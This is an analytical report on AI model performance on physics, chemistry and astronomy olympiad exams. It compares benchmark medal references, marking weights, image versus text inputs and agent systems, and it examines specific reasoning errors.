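A gold reference is the human theory score that a study treats as equal to a gold medal. GPT-5, which came out shortly after IPhO 2025, scored 21.8 out of 30 on that exam when the medallists marked its answers. This is a gold-medal score in HiPhO, which puts gold at 19.7, but a silver in ScienceArena, which puts gold at 23.4 and silver at 17.0.

No official number can settle the matter, because the IPhO awards medals on the combined score for theory and experiment. Yu and colleagues use the lowest theory score of any gold medallist. Zhao and colleagues describe their references only as "theory-score aggregates from the official rankings". Qiu and colleagues provide the figures needed to compare them. They also calculated where gold would fall if the 37 medals had gone to the 37 best theory scores. The official IChO 2026 results allow the same calculations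 for chemistry:

| Possible gold reference | IPhO 2025 theory (of 30) | IChO 2026 theory (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest theory score of any gold medallist | 19.4 (Qiu) or 19.7 (Yu) | 32.36 |
| Last gold place if only theory counted | 20.8 | 35.48 |
| Median theory score of gold medallists | 22.8 | 42.55 |
| Reference used in ScienceArena | 23.4 | 36.6, taken from 2025 |

Both teams describe the same quantity, so the small difference between 19.4 and 19.7 is unexplained. ScienceArena's 23.4 is a different quantity, since more than half of the real gold medallists scored below it. Its silver and bronze references are also 4 to 5 points higher than HiPhO's. All three references could be the average scores of their medal groups, although Zhao and colleagues don't confirm that.

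GPT-5's score of 21.8 would have been among the 37 best theory scores, but a typical gold medallist scored higher. This description is more useful than either medal label, and it doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

The lowest theory score of any medallist is a weak reference point because it can come from a student who did badly in theory but very well in the laboratory. At the 2026 IChO, the gold medallist with 32.36 points in theory scored 35.59 out of 40 in the practical. Sixteen students scored higher in theory but did not win gold.

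HiPhO's medal table also mixes several definitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro won "gold" in 12 of the 13 exams. Four of those are from a regional contest in southern China and its mechanics test, for which the organisers publish only the scores of Hong Kong students. Two more are from F=MA, a US qualifying test that awards no medals. But HiPhO is strict on the Nordic-Baltic exam, where the cutoff based on human scores includes points for experiments, for which the model gets zero.

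### An estimated gold line for chemistry

Xu and colleagues had no official medal lines for the 2025 IChO, so they estimated one from the 2021 contest. That contest was theory-only, and its first problem alone counted for 11% of the marks, according to the International Chemistry Olympiad's *Theoretical exam final Solution*. The mean score was 43.91 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 24.26. If scores follow a normal curve, the top 10% begin 1.28 standard deviations above the mean:

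43.91 + 1.28 × 24.26 = 75.0

In 2026, the mean theory score was 33.6% and the standard deviation 19.9%, so the same formula puts gold at 59.1%. The student who ranked 36th in theory, at the edge of the top 10%, scored 61.0%, so the normal curve is a reasonable approximation. Using one year's line for another year's exam is a larger problem, since the formula gives 75% for 2021 and 59% for 2026.

For 2025, ScienceArena's reference of 36.6 out of 60 is 61%. Even the number of gold medals that year is unclear. The UAE Ministry of Education, which hosted the contest, counted 30, but the University of Cambridge reported that a British gold medallist had placed 40th. *International Chemistry Olympiad 2025* (2025) lists 354 contestants, and under the rules 10 to 12% of them, or about 36 to 42 students, should win gold. The ministry's figure is therefore probably too low.

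The gap between 61% and 75% matters for ChemO's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.6 out of 100 without extra help, which is below the estimated gold line but well above 61. The score itself also depends on ChemO's use of raw points instead of the official weights:

| Problem | Weight in ChemO | Official share of theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isocaryophyllene | 9% | 10.0% |
| 2. Rapamycin | 17% | 10.8% |
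| 3. Palladium lanterns | 29% | 12.5% |
| 4. Tennis balls | 10% | 10.0% |
| 5. Desalination | 4% | 10.8% |
| 6. CO₂ reduction | 6% | 10.0% |
| 7. Crude oil | 6% | 11.7% |
| 8. Carbon monoxide | 9% | 12.5% |
| 9. Enzymes | 10% | 11.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the lantern problem and got full marks on the desalination problem. Applying the IChO theory paper's weights to its results for each problem raises its total from 70.6 to about 75, which is the estimated gold line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total rises by about 8 points to roughly 72.

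The weights hardly affect ChemO's best result, which would change from 93.6 to about 93. But this result came from an agent system that also received the molecules in the figures as structured text, help that students did not have.

ScienceArena also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IChO, and the medallists gave it 36.71 points out of 60, or 61%. ChemO's figure for the same model and exam, with the official weights, is about 75%. The two versions asked for structures in different forms, and ChemO's stereocentre question revealed part of the answer. ScienceArena counts 36.71 as gold, but that is only 0.11 points above its reference score, far less than the usual variation between runs.

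### What the 2026 medals required

The International Chemistry Olympiad's protocol for 2026 gives the fullest picture of human performance. Students did much worse in theory than in the practical, averaging 33.6% in theory and 63.6% (25.46 points out of 40) in the practical. The best theory score was 56.15. Medals depended on the combined score out of 100, with gold starting at 67.95, silver at 54.77 and bronze at 38.89.

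Zhao and colleagues awarded medals on the 2026 theory paper using their 2025 reference scores, which were 36.6 for gold, 28.7 for silver and 26.3 for bronze. All 14 models were released before the exam, and an AI model marked their answers. Eleven reached gold. The same eleven would reach gold under either of two cutoffs from the 2026 results, 35.48 (the last gold place by theory score alone) or 32.36 (the lowest theory score of a gold medallist). GPT-5.4 scored half a point below the lower cutoff. Of the 2026 figures, only the gold medallists' median theory score of 42.55 would reduce the number of golds, because ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scored 40.50.

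MiniMax M2.7 would move from bronze to silver, because its 27.51 points would place it about 100th in the theory exam and 115 students won gold or silver. The old reference scores for silver and bronze are only 2.4 points apart, which seems too close for two medals that together go to more than half of the contestants.

All of these comparisons leave out the practical exam. In the International Chemistry Olympiad's *Practical Exam* (2025), a single laboratory task, "Exploring the AminOasis", counted for 15% of the whole contest, twice as much as the heaviest theory problem.

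Under the real rules, a contestant with a perfect 60 points in theory and none in the practical would have received silver in 2026, not gold. With no practical points, Gemini 3.5 Flash's 54.91 would have just earned silver and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.18 would have earned bronze. A student with 54.91 in theory needed 13.04 points from the practical to win gold, about half the average practical score. A student at ScienceArena's gold reference of 36.6 needed 31.35, well above average. The practical also affected the top places, as the student with the best theory score got 30.28 in the practical and finished fifth overall.

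## Which parts of chemistry do the tests cover, and where do models lose marks?

The 2025 IChO theory paper asks students to count the isomers of a palladium cage, work out how fast a tennis ball loses pressure and draw molecules from a synthesis of the drug rapamycin. AI models answer some of these questions almost perfectly and get no marks for others. Most of the marks they lose are on questions about molecular structure. Researchers disagree about whether the models misread the drawings or reason badly about the molecules.

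### What one theory paper covers

Xu and colleagues labelled the 59 questions in ChemO, their machine-gradable version of the exam paper, by field and by task. The task labels include "structure building", which means working out a molecule and writing down its structure. "Identification" includes choosing the right reagent for a reaction, and "enumeration" means filling in tables, for example with the number of isomers of each type.

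| Field | Structure building | Identification | Calculation | Enumeration | Mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic (Problems 1, 2) | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Inorganic (3, 8) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Physical (4, 5, 6) | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Analytical (7) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Biochemistry (9) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 59 |

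Physical chemistry has 14 of the 18 calculations and no structures, while organic chemistry and biochemistry have 12 of the 17 structures and no calculations. A low score in organic chemistry may therefore reflect trouble with structures more than limited knowledge of organic reactions.

Only four questions are labeled as covering mechanisms, the step-by-step accounts of how bonds break and form, although mechanisms are central to organic chemistry. Two of the four are in the tennis-ball problem, where students identify four substances and write equations for five reactions.

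Nine problems cannot cover all of chemistry. In 2025 no problem had electrochemical cells, crystal structures or radioactivity as its main subject, whereas the 2019 problem on splitting water relied on electrolysis. The data sheet in IChO's theory paper lists infrared absorptions but has no table for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a standard technique for working out structures. Xu and colleagues list mass and infrared spectra among the paper's materials, but no NMR spectra, so a model could read NMR spectra badly without losing marks on ChemO.

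Larger collections have fewer gaps. ScienceArena has five chemistry exams from 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collects 473 questions from USNCO papers set between 1999 and 2025. It includes only multiple-choice questions with an image, so it has none of the national exam's written problems.

### Calculations and structures

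Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to sort ScienceArena's questions into subfields, without showing it any model's answers. They then pooled the marks of all the models they tested. Each mark in the table is for one model's answer to one question.

| Subfield | Share of points earned | Marks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical chemistry and spectroscopy | 86.6% | 60 |
| Physical chemistry | 78.4% | 719 |
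| Organic structure | 71.8% | 419 |
| Inorganic and coordination chemistry | 56.8% | 383 |
| Stereochemistry | 34.7% | 187 |

Average scores are far lower in stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space, than in any other area. But 14 models took the exams, so the 187 marks could come from as few as 14 different questions, and the 60 marks in analytical chemistry from as few as five. The averages also mix strong and weak models, so they don't show where the best ones lose marks.

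Results on ChemO show the same split. Xu and colleagues tested three models released before the exam (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) and one released after it (Alibaba's Qwen3-VL). All four earned more than 90% of the points on the three physical chemistry problems without any help, and between about 50% and 65% on the other six problems.

Some of the difficulty in inorganic chemistry also comes from working out how the parts of a molecule are arranged in space. In the lantern problem, four ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) join two palladium ions. Each ligand can be left- or right-handed and can point up or down. Students have to decide which of 16 combinations differ from their own mirror images, then count the isomers of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 46% of the points on this problem.

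In ScienceArena, models earned 63.3% of the points on chemistry questions that depend on a figure and 83.1% on those that don't. In physics the gap was only about 2 percentage points. Every model received four of the five chemistry exams as text, with written descriptions in place of the figures, so difficulty reading images can't explain most of the chemistry gap. The descriptions may leave out details of a molecule, or the questions with figures may be harder.

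### A failure on the way to rapamycin

Problem 2 of the 2025 paper follows part of the first laboratory synthesis of rapamycin. Question 2.2 covers an aldol reaction, which joins two molecules that each contain a carbon double-bonded to oxygen (C=O). One molecule loses a hydrogen from the carbon next to its C=O group and becomes an enolate. That carbon then bonds to the C=O carbon of the other molecule, an aldehyde.

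The two carbon atoms that join become stereocentres. Each can have either of two arrangements, so four products are possible, and only one has the arrangement needed for rapamycin. To get that one, the chemists used a method named after David Evans. They attached a temporary ring-shaped group, called an auxiliary, which blocks one side of the enolate so the aldehyde has to approach from the other.

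Chemists predict the result with the Zimmerman–Traxler model. A boron atom binds an oxygen atom from each molecule, and as the new bond forms, the boron, the two oxygens and three carbons make a six-membered ring shaped like a reclining chair. After placing every group on the chair, a chemist can work out the arrangement at both new stereocentres.

The exam shows this ring with eight numbered positions, two of them already filled in. The auxiliary belongs at position 3. Position 4 stays empty because the carbon there has a double bond and can't hold another group. A hydrogen atom goes at position 5, the enolate's side chain at 6, the rest of the aldehyde at 7, and the aldehyde's hydrogen at 8. IChO's marking scheme gives this part 15 points: 5 for bringing the aldehyde in from the correct side, 5 for having positions 5 and 6 the right way round, and 5 for doing the same with 7 and 8. Drawing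 the product is worth another 4 points.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, released ten months after the exam, got 0 out of 15 and 0 out of 4 from ScienceArena's model judge. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model explained the aldol reaction fluently but treated the enolate as a textbook one, with at most a methyl group as its side chain. The enolate in the exam has a longer side chain that ends in a six-membered ring. The model also put groups in the wrong positions.

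It also missed an easier route to the last 4 points. According to the marking scheme, students can work out the product's stereochemistry from the structure of rapamycin, which the paper provides. A student who had never heard of the Zimmerman–Traxler model could look for the same two carbon atoms in the finished drug. Getting those two right would have earned 2 points even if other parts of the drawing were wrong.

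ScienceArena gave the models the 2025 paper as text, so misreading an image can't explain this failure. The written description of the side chain may have been unclear. But a model that replaces an unusual molecule with a familiar one has also made a reasoning mistake, since it should at least detect that the pieces no longer form rapamycin.

ChemO's results for the same problem look very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, earned 15 of the 17 points without help. Even if it lost both missing points on question 2.2, it would still have earned at least half of that question's marks. The marking may explain some of the difference. In ChemO's public data, the answer for the aldol product is a description in words instead of a SMILES string, so a marker could not have checked the exact structure against it.

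The medallists who marked IChO 2025 answers for ScienceArena saw similar mistakes. In part 1.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a molecular formula in the exam might contain a typo, then used the wrong carbon skeleton and got no points. In part 1.6, its account of the reactions was partly reasonable, but its molecules had two fused rings instead of three, and it got no points for any of the three compounds.

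### What happens without the images

Cui and colleagues tested 40 multimodal models on their USNCO questions, 204 from local exams and 269 from national ones. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and a program checks the model's chosen letter. GPT-5 scored 93.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.0% and o3 90.2%. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, since they had been public for up to 26 years and GPT-5 came out after all of the exams.

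Open-weight models did much worse, and the best of them, Intern-S1, scored 58.2%. Training on chemistry did not make up for weaker general ability. ChemVLM, a model built for chemistry, did barely better than guessing, with 30.1% for its smaller version and 28.9% for its larger one.

On the 16 image questions in the 2025 national exam, GPT-5 averaged 86.3%, against an estimated 44.6% for students. Cui and colleagues derived the student figure from published cutoff scores, so it's a rough guide to how students did on these questions.

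The instructions affected the scores. Cui and colleagues told the models to answer with a letter and no explanation. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 still work through a question internally before answering, but GPT-4.1-mini does not. When the team asked GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step, its score rose from 48% to 75% on the local questions and from 52% to 71% on the national ones. The images were the same, so many of its earlier mistakes must have come from a lack of reasoning rather than from misreading the images.

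The type of image mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 97% on questions with tables and at least 85% on questions with charts. GPT-5 scored from the high 80s to the low 90s on molecular structures and laboratory apparatus. Cui and colleagues conclude that images specific to chemistry are harder than general ones, but the ranges for charts and structures overlap. GPT-4.1 did better on structures (about 63% to 65%) than on tables (about 49% to 55%). Tables often require a calculation, which is hard to do without working through the steps.

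To measure how much the models depend on images, the team removed them. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by 35.8 points on the local questions and 41.3 on the national ones, but it still got about half of the questions right, twice what guessing would give. Some questions must be answerable from the words and options alone, and the model may have remembered others.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the smallest models, scored 2.4 points higher on the local questions without the images. That is about five more correct answers out of 204, from a starting score of only 31%, so the gain could easily be chance. Cui and colleagues take it as a sign that images can distract weak models.

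*AI vs. the Olympiad*, a plain-language account of the study, advises chemists to treat current models as "brilliant but visually imperfect collaborators". The image test supports only part of this description, because it shows that strong models use the images but doesn't measure how well they read them. A model would lose a lot of marks without the drawings whether it had read them all correctly or misread one in ten.

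### What happens with extra text

Xu and colleagues tried the opposite approach and gave models more information about the images. Along with the original images, the models received SMILES strings for the molecules and lists of reagents, conditions and products for the reaction schemes.

The team also built an agent system called ChemLabs, in which one model plays several roles. As a manager, it splits a problem into separate questions and sends each to a solver with instructions for that type of task. If a question depends on an image, another call to the model can describe it first. A reviewer then refines the draft answer. One auditor checks the chemistry, for example whether the atoms balance, and another checks the logic and arithmetic. If either finds an error, the reviewer corrects the answer and the auditors check it again.

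Each of the four models took the exam in four ways:

| Model | Alone | With agent system | With text versions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.2 | 70.9 | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 59.0 | 64.4 | 76.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |

Every model gained more from the text versions than from the agent system, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reading images is the main bottleneck. Their best evidence is Problem 1, on isocaryophyllene, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.6 to 6.5 out of 9 when it received the text, and o3's rose from 0.3 to 6.6.

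Besides having trouble reading the images, the models made mistakes that more careful work could fix. Once they had the text, adding the agent system raised their scores by another 9 to 13 points, although it gave them no new information about the images. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, this gain was bigger than the gain from the text alone.

The gains also depend heavily on a single problem. Of the 23 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained with both kinds of help, 15.2 came from the lantern problem, which ChemO weights at more than twice its official share. With the official weights, the total gain would be about 18 points, with 6.6 from the lantern problem and 5.4 from the crude oil problem.

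A few answers can make a large difference to the lantern score. In one table, students mark 16 combinations as chiral (different from their mirror image) or achiral. The IChO marking scheme subtracts the number of wrong boxes from the number of right ones to get x, then awards

points = 20 / (1 + e^(−0.5(x − 8)))

Correcting two boxes, from 12 right and 4 wrong to 14 right and 2 wrong, raises x from 8 to 12 and the answer's score from 10 points to 17.6. If ChemO kept this formula, that correction would add 2 points to a model's total out of 100. Xu and colleagues report one score for each model and set-up, so readers can't tell how much of a gain might be luck.

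The added text may also help models write their answers. For example, the text for Problem 1 includes the SMILES string of a molecule formed when ozone reacts with isocaryophyllene. Ozone cuts carbon–carbon double bonds and leaves a C=O group at each cut end. A model can reverse this reaction largely by editing the given string, which is easier than writing a new one from a drawing. Since ChemO requires the answer in SMILES, a higher score may reflect less trouble with the notation as well as better information about the image.

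### Do models fail to see or fail to reason?

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues appears to contradict ChemO. Twelve models answered 12 questions with the original image, a written description of it, or neither. Averaged over physics, chemistry and biology, the models scored 72.8% with images, 71.7% with descriptions and 49.9% with neither. The difference between images and descriptions is small enough to be chance.

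In chemistry, including the image raised models' scores by 36 points, while replacing it with a written description raised them by about 31. Even with the image, models lost almost half of the marks, and using a description instead didn't recover them.

Xu and colleagues added text to the images, while Zhao and colleagues replaced the images with text. A model may do better when it can compare a drawing with a written version than when it has only one of them, even if the two are equally useful alone, and neither team's results rule this out.

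The kind of text also differed, since SMILES strings are exact and prose can be vague. *ChemVTS-Bench* (2025), another test of multimodal models, similarly argues that chemistry is hard for them because it depends on two- and three-dimensional structures that are difficult to put into words. This would explain why images kept a small advantage in chemistry but not in physics or biology.

Newer models may also read images better. ChemO's models are all from 2025, while the multimodal models in ScienceArena's main results came out between December 2025 and May 2026. If the image experiment used similar models, they may have needed less help with the drawings. ChemO's results give this only mixed support. Qwen3-VL, the newest of its four models, gained least from the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, even though they came out within months of each other.

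Zhao and colleagues' chemistry result comes from four questions. ChemO has 59 questions, but its largest gain comes mostly from one problem. A different choice of questions could change either result by several points.

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) uses no images, so models can't lose marks by misreading them. It has 5,111 questions based on 849 molecules, each written as a SMILES string. The model has to count a molecule's rings or other features, identify which atoms those features contain, or produce a new molecule with certain features. Chemistry software works out the correct answers, so the test doesn't need a model as a judge.

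The best of the 38 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, scored 47.5%. With less time to reason but the same information about the molecules, it scored 26.5%. The ten best models all did worse when the string representing a molecule was rewritten in another valid form, which suggests that they partly rely on familiar patterns of characters.

Bartmann and colleagues also examined 300 pieces of written reasoning from questions that no model could answer. The models usually handled basic SMILES and rings but had more trouble with stereochemistry and with functional groups, the small groups of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. A common mistake was to read the labels R and S directly from the symbols @ and @@, a shortcut that happens to give the right answer on ChemO's stereocentre question.

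All 38 models have openly available weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. Many questions also ask for several features at once and give credit only if every answer is right. Still, these models failed on the same kind of chemistry where models lose marks in olympiads, even though they had no images to interpret.

Some of the 2025 models probably lost many marks through poor reading, above all Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on Problem 1. Reasoning about structures is a separate weakness with broader evidence, since models made errors in it whether they were given images, descriptions or exact strings. A clearer test would give newer models a whole theory paper in three versions, with images, with SMILES strings and with both, and ask for the answers in the same form each time.

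### What newer models have changed

The best models now lose few marks on the international theory paper. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released before the 2026 exam, scored 54.91 out of 60 on it, as marked by an AI judge. It must therefore have answered most of the questions about structures correctly, unless the paper had very few of them.

In ScienceArena's results for that exam, some models received the original pages and others received only text. The four best had the pages, but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 49.46 from text alone, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (45.99) and GPT-5.4 (31.87), which both had the pages. A model can therefore do well on the chemistry olympiad without seeing the drawings, provided that someone describes them carefully. The comparison doesn't measure how much the images helped, because the models differ in many other ways.

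The Chinese national final is still much harder for models. On the 2025 paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.28 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.60. None of the other 12 models reached 60, although all of them came out after the exam. One question asks for the key intermediates in a rearrangement that leads to the natural product trigonoliimine C. The Gemini answers that Zhao and colleagues examined described a plausible route but did not give the right intermediate structures, and earned 0 out of 6.

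## What do the physics, astronomy and biology exams test that chemistry does not?

Physics students mostly derive formulas, put numbers into them and measure values on graphs, and each step tends to depend on the one before. Drawings carried only 0.6 of the 30 theory points at IPhO 2025, while 17 of the 59 parts of that year's chemistry paper asked for a molecule's structure. Astronomy adds geometry on a sphere and long tables of observations to plot. Biology has about a hundred short tasks, most with a fixed choice of answers.

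### Formulas and graphs in physics

HiPhO, a benchmark Yu and colleagues released in September 2025, contains 360 problems with 519 questions. They come from 13 exams in seven competitions, ranging from the IPhO to F=MA, the American qualifying test. About 45% of the answers are formulas and 27% are numbers. The team had each of 30 models attempt every problem eight times and averaged the scores. Most of the models came out between April and August 2025, after the 2024 exams and around the time of the 2025 ones.

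Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of any model on IPhO 2025, with 22.7 of the 29.4 points available to models, but 21 of the 37 human gold medallists scored higher. The hardest exam for the models was the 2025 European Physics Olympiad, which emphasises creative problem solving. None of the 30 models reached its gold-medal cutoff of 16.5 points out of 30. The best model scored 14.9 and the best student scored 27.0.

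Yu and colleagues also sorted the problems by what their figures are for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell as the figures became more important:

| Role of the figure | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No figure | 86% |
| Illustrates a situation that the text describes | 81% |
| Defines variables or a layout | 75% |
| Contains data that the text does not give | 67% |

Another model, xAI's Grok 4, scored only 51% on the last group. The groups contain different problems, so some of the decline may come from harder physics. In ScienceArena, physics questions with figures were only about 2 percentage points harder than those without. But the models received most of its exams as text, and when a description gives the position of a peak, the model doesn't have to measure it.

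Models can earn many physics points without seeing the figures. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, two open-weight models that accept only text, each reached gold in eight of HiPhO's exams. Intern-S1, the best open-weight model that accepts images, did so in four.

It is harder to say which fields of physics are difficult. In HiPhO, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% in thermodynamics and 55% in optics, where problems require careful reading of ray diagrams or long derivations about waves. In ScienceArena, thermodynamics had the lowest average of the five physics fields listed, which did not include optics, at 74.1%. The two benchmarks combine results from different models and exams, so a field's rank may reflect a few hard problems more than the field itself.

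### Giving a model tools

Physics Supernova, the agent system built by Qiu and colleagues, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro two tools that address these difficulties. One sends a high-resolution figure to a separate model call with a precise measuring task. The other checks a draft solution for errors and for whether the result makes physical sense. A "manager" alternates between reasoning steps and tool calls, and chooses which tool to use and when.

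Human experts marked five runs on the IPhO 2025 theory exam. The system averaged 23.5 points out of 30, which would have placed 14th among the 406 contestants. The model alone averaged 21.4, enough for 30th place.

| Version | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.02 | 6.08 | 8.40 | 23.5 |
| Without the image tool | 8.58 | 5.98 | 8.26 | 22.8 |
| Without the reviewer | 8.62 | 5.54 | 8.26 | 22.4 |
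| Model alone | 8.46 | 5.30 | 7.66 | 21.4 |

Removing the image tool lowered the total by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, given five runs. The drop on Problem 1 is more convincing, because scores on it varied little and the problem requires accurate measurements.

One of those measurements comes from the graph of radio signals from hydrogen in the Milky Way. Without the tool, the model read the first of the graph's three peaks, which is at 0.03 MHz, as 0.05 MHz in three of five tries and as 0.04 MHz in the other two. A reading of 0.05 MHz makes the calculated speed of that hydrogen source two-thirds too high, even if the rest of the physics is correct. The tool reduced the average error across the three peaks from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz.

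Problem 2 was the hardest for students too, and a score of about 5 out of 10 was enough for the top tenth. The agent system earned 3.62 of the 6.7 points on its last part, which is about a clock powered by changes in air pressure. The 3.08 points it lost there were nearly half of its total loss on the exam.

### A force with the wrong sign

The medallists who marked GPT-5's answers for ScienceArena also gave it no points on parts C.1 and C.2 of the clock problem, each worth one point. According to Zhao and colleagues, it missed a constraint on the total force and never worked through the possible cases. Its detailed equations described the wrong physical situation.

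According to Zhao and colleagues, models typically fail in physics by making a wrong approximation or defining a variable badly at the start, then reasoning consistently from that mistake through the later parts of the problem.

GPT-5 also lost 0.2 of the 0.5 points on part B.2 of Problem 1 because it used the wrong point on the correct curve. The curve appears in one of the exam's two faulty figures, which may partly explain the mistake.

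Huang found a subtler mistake in the clock problem while building his agent system on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Part C.2 asks for the force that a cable exerts on a mass when the mass is a distance X from its central position. The answer is

T ≈ kX, where k = 4S_b S_c ρg / (S_b + S_c)

Here S_b and S_c are areas, ρ is a density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. All are positive, so the force points away from the centre and gets stronger as the mass moves outwards. In 5 of 20 raw solutions, the model wrote T ≈ −kX instead, which is the force of a spring pulling the mass back.

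The two signs lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose this were the only force on a mass m, released from rest at a distance X₀. With the correct sign, its position would be

X = X₀ cosh(t√(k/m))

and with the wrong one

X = X₀ cos(t√(k/m))

At time t = 3√(m/k), the first formula puts the mass ten times as far from the centre as it started, while the second, which describes an endless oscillation, puts it on the other side of the centre at almost its original distance.

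Part C.3 starts from the result of C.2. The model had already derived the correct formula in all 20 raw solutions to C.3, but in 5 of them it added a minus sign when copying the formula. Huang suspects the model's training is responsible, because forces proportional to displacement usually have a minus sign in physics problems. He didn't test this, but the mistake resembles the one in the rapamycin problem, where a model replaced an unusual molecule with a textbook one.

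### Combining solutions and measuring with code

Huang's system removes such errors by comparing solutions. For each part of Problem 2, it works in three steps:

1. The model writes four solutions independently.
2. It receives them in two pairs. For each pair, it looks for errors in both solutions and writes a corrected one.
3. It combines the two corrected solutions in the same way. The result becomes the official answer and part of the context for the next part.

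Whenever Huang's system combined a solution with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, the new solution had the right sign. A vote could not have settled these cases, because two conflicting solutions have no majority. Combining solutions works because a model can more easily tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than find an error in a single solution.

The error rate shows why four solutions are enough. If each has a one in four chance of a wrong sign, and one correct solution is always enough to fix the others, then the final answer is wrong only when all of them are:

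| Solutions combined | Chance of a wrong sign on one part | Chance that C.2 and C.3 are both right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 56% |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 88% |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 99% |

Huang roughly estimates that a version with two solutions would get a perfect score on Problem 2 about 90% of the time, close to the 88% in the table. However, the method would not catch a mistake that appears in every solution, such as a missing constraint, because the solutions would agree.

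Problems 1 and 3 need measurements, so Huang added a procedure for them. The model first solves a part of the problem by looking at the figure, and a second call checks whether the solution relies on a measurement. If it does, a fresh call gives the model only the figure and a list of what to measure. The model can write Python code that locates objects in the image and counts pixels, or it can read the value directly. Reading directly works better when a point lies exactly on a grid line. The code occasionally finds the wrong object, so the system measures three times and takes the median. The model then rewrites its solution with the new numbers.

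Huang marked the system's answers himself and gave them 30 out of 30 in all five runs, on his corrected version of an exam older than the model. This shows little about how much the procedure adds, since he didn't also mark answers the model gave without it. ScienceArena's AI judge gave the same model 27.30 and 29.45 without the procedure, so the procedure probably adds no more than a few points. The improvement over Physics Supernova's 23.5 must therefore come mostly from a stronger model.

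By 2026, the best models came close to a perfect score on the IPhO theory paper without an agent system. In ScienceArena, where an AI model marked the answers, six of the 14 models scored 29.75 out of 30 on that year's paper, and the other eight scored between 20.75 and 28. All 14 were released before the exam.

### Astronomy adds a sphere and a pile of data

The International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics (IOAA) has a theory exam, a data-analysis exam and an observation exam under the sky or with instruments. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad on Astronomy & Astrophysics* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the first two, using 49 theory problems and 8 data-analysis problems from 2022 to 2025. Two former contestants who had become team leaders each marked every answer independently, then agreed on the scores.

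| Model | Theory | Data analysis | Theory problems with geometry | Other theory problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 90.4% |
| o3 | 77.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7% | 54.8% | 52.8% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 52.4% | 70.3% |

The 2025 exam took place in August, after the knowledge cutoff of all five models (the date when, according to its developer, a model's main training data ends). GPT-5 scored 86.8% on the theory problems, more than any student. The median student scored 19.6%, so even Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the models, would have come tenth with 60.2%.

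All five models did worse on geometry, by 13 to 25 percentage points. Astronomers describe positions in the sky as points on a sphere, where the rules for flat triangles fail. For example, take two stars that are each 60° from the celestial pole, in directions 90° apart. Pythagoras' theorem would give a distance of √(60² + 60²) = 84.9° between them. On a sphere, the distance c follows from

cos c = cos 60° × cos 60° = 0.25

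which gives 75.5°. GPT-5 sometimes wrote equations that break the rules of this geometry. The models also confused different kinds of year, such as the tropical year, which follows the seasons, and the sidereal year, which follows the stars and is about 20 minutes longer.

Most of the geometry problems describe the arrangement clearly in words, so poor reading of images can't explain the whole gap. In chemistry, models similarly lose marks on stereochemistry, the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, even when they receive an exact text version. Pinheiro and colleagues note that students can sketch while they think, but the models cannot. Conceptual and geometric errors together accounted for 60 to 70% of the points the models lost on theory problems, far more than arithmetic errors did.

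The data-analysis exam produces a different pattern of errors. Contestants calculate many values from long tables, brightness measurements and spectra, then plot them. The models had to write code to draw the graphs, and the markers accepted a description in words when the code didn't run. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points mostly by misreading plots, while the other three models lost them mostly by making bad ones. Calculation errors mattered more here because the marking schemes give many points for filling in the tables.

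GPT-5's average of 88.5% should be treated with some caution, because the model scored between 90 and 100% on the three older data-analysis exams but 72.3% on the 2025 exam, the only one held after its knowledge cutoff. The 2025 score was still high enough for sixth place. With only two problems a year, the difference may be due to chance.

### Biology and its answer key

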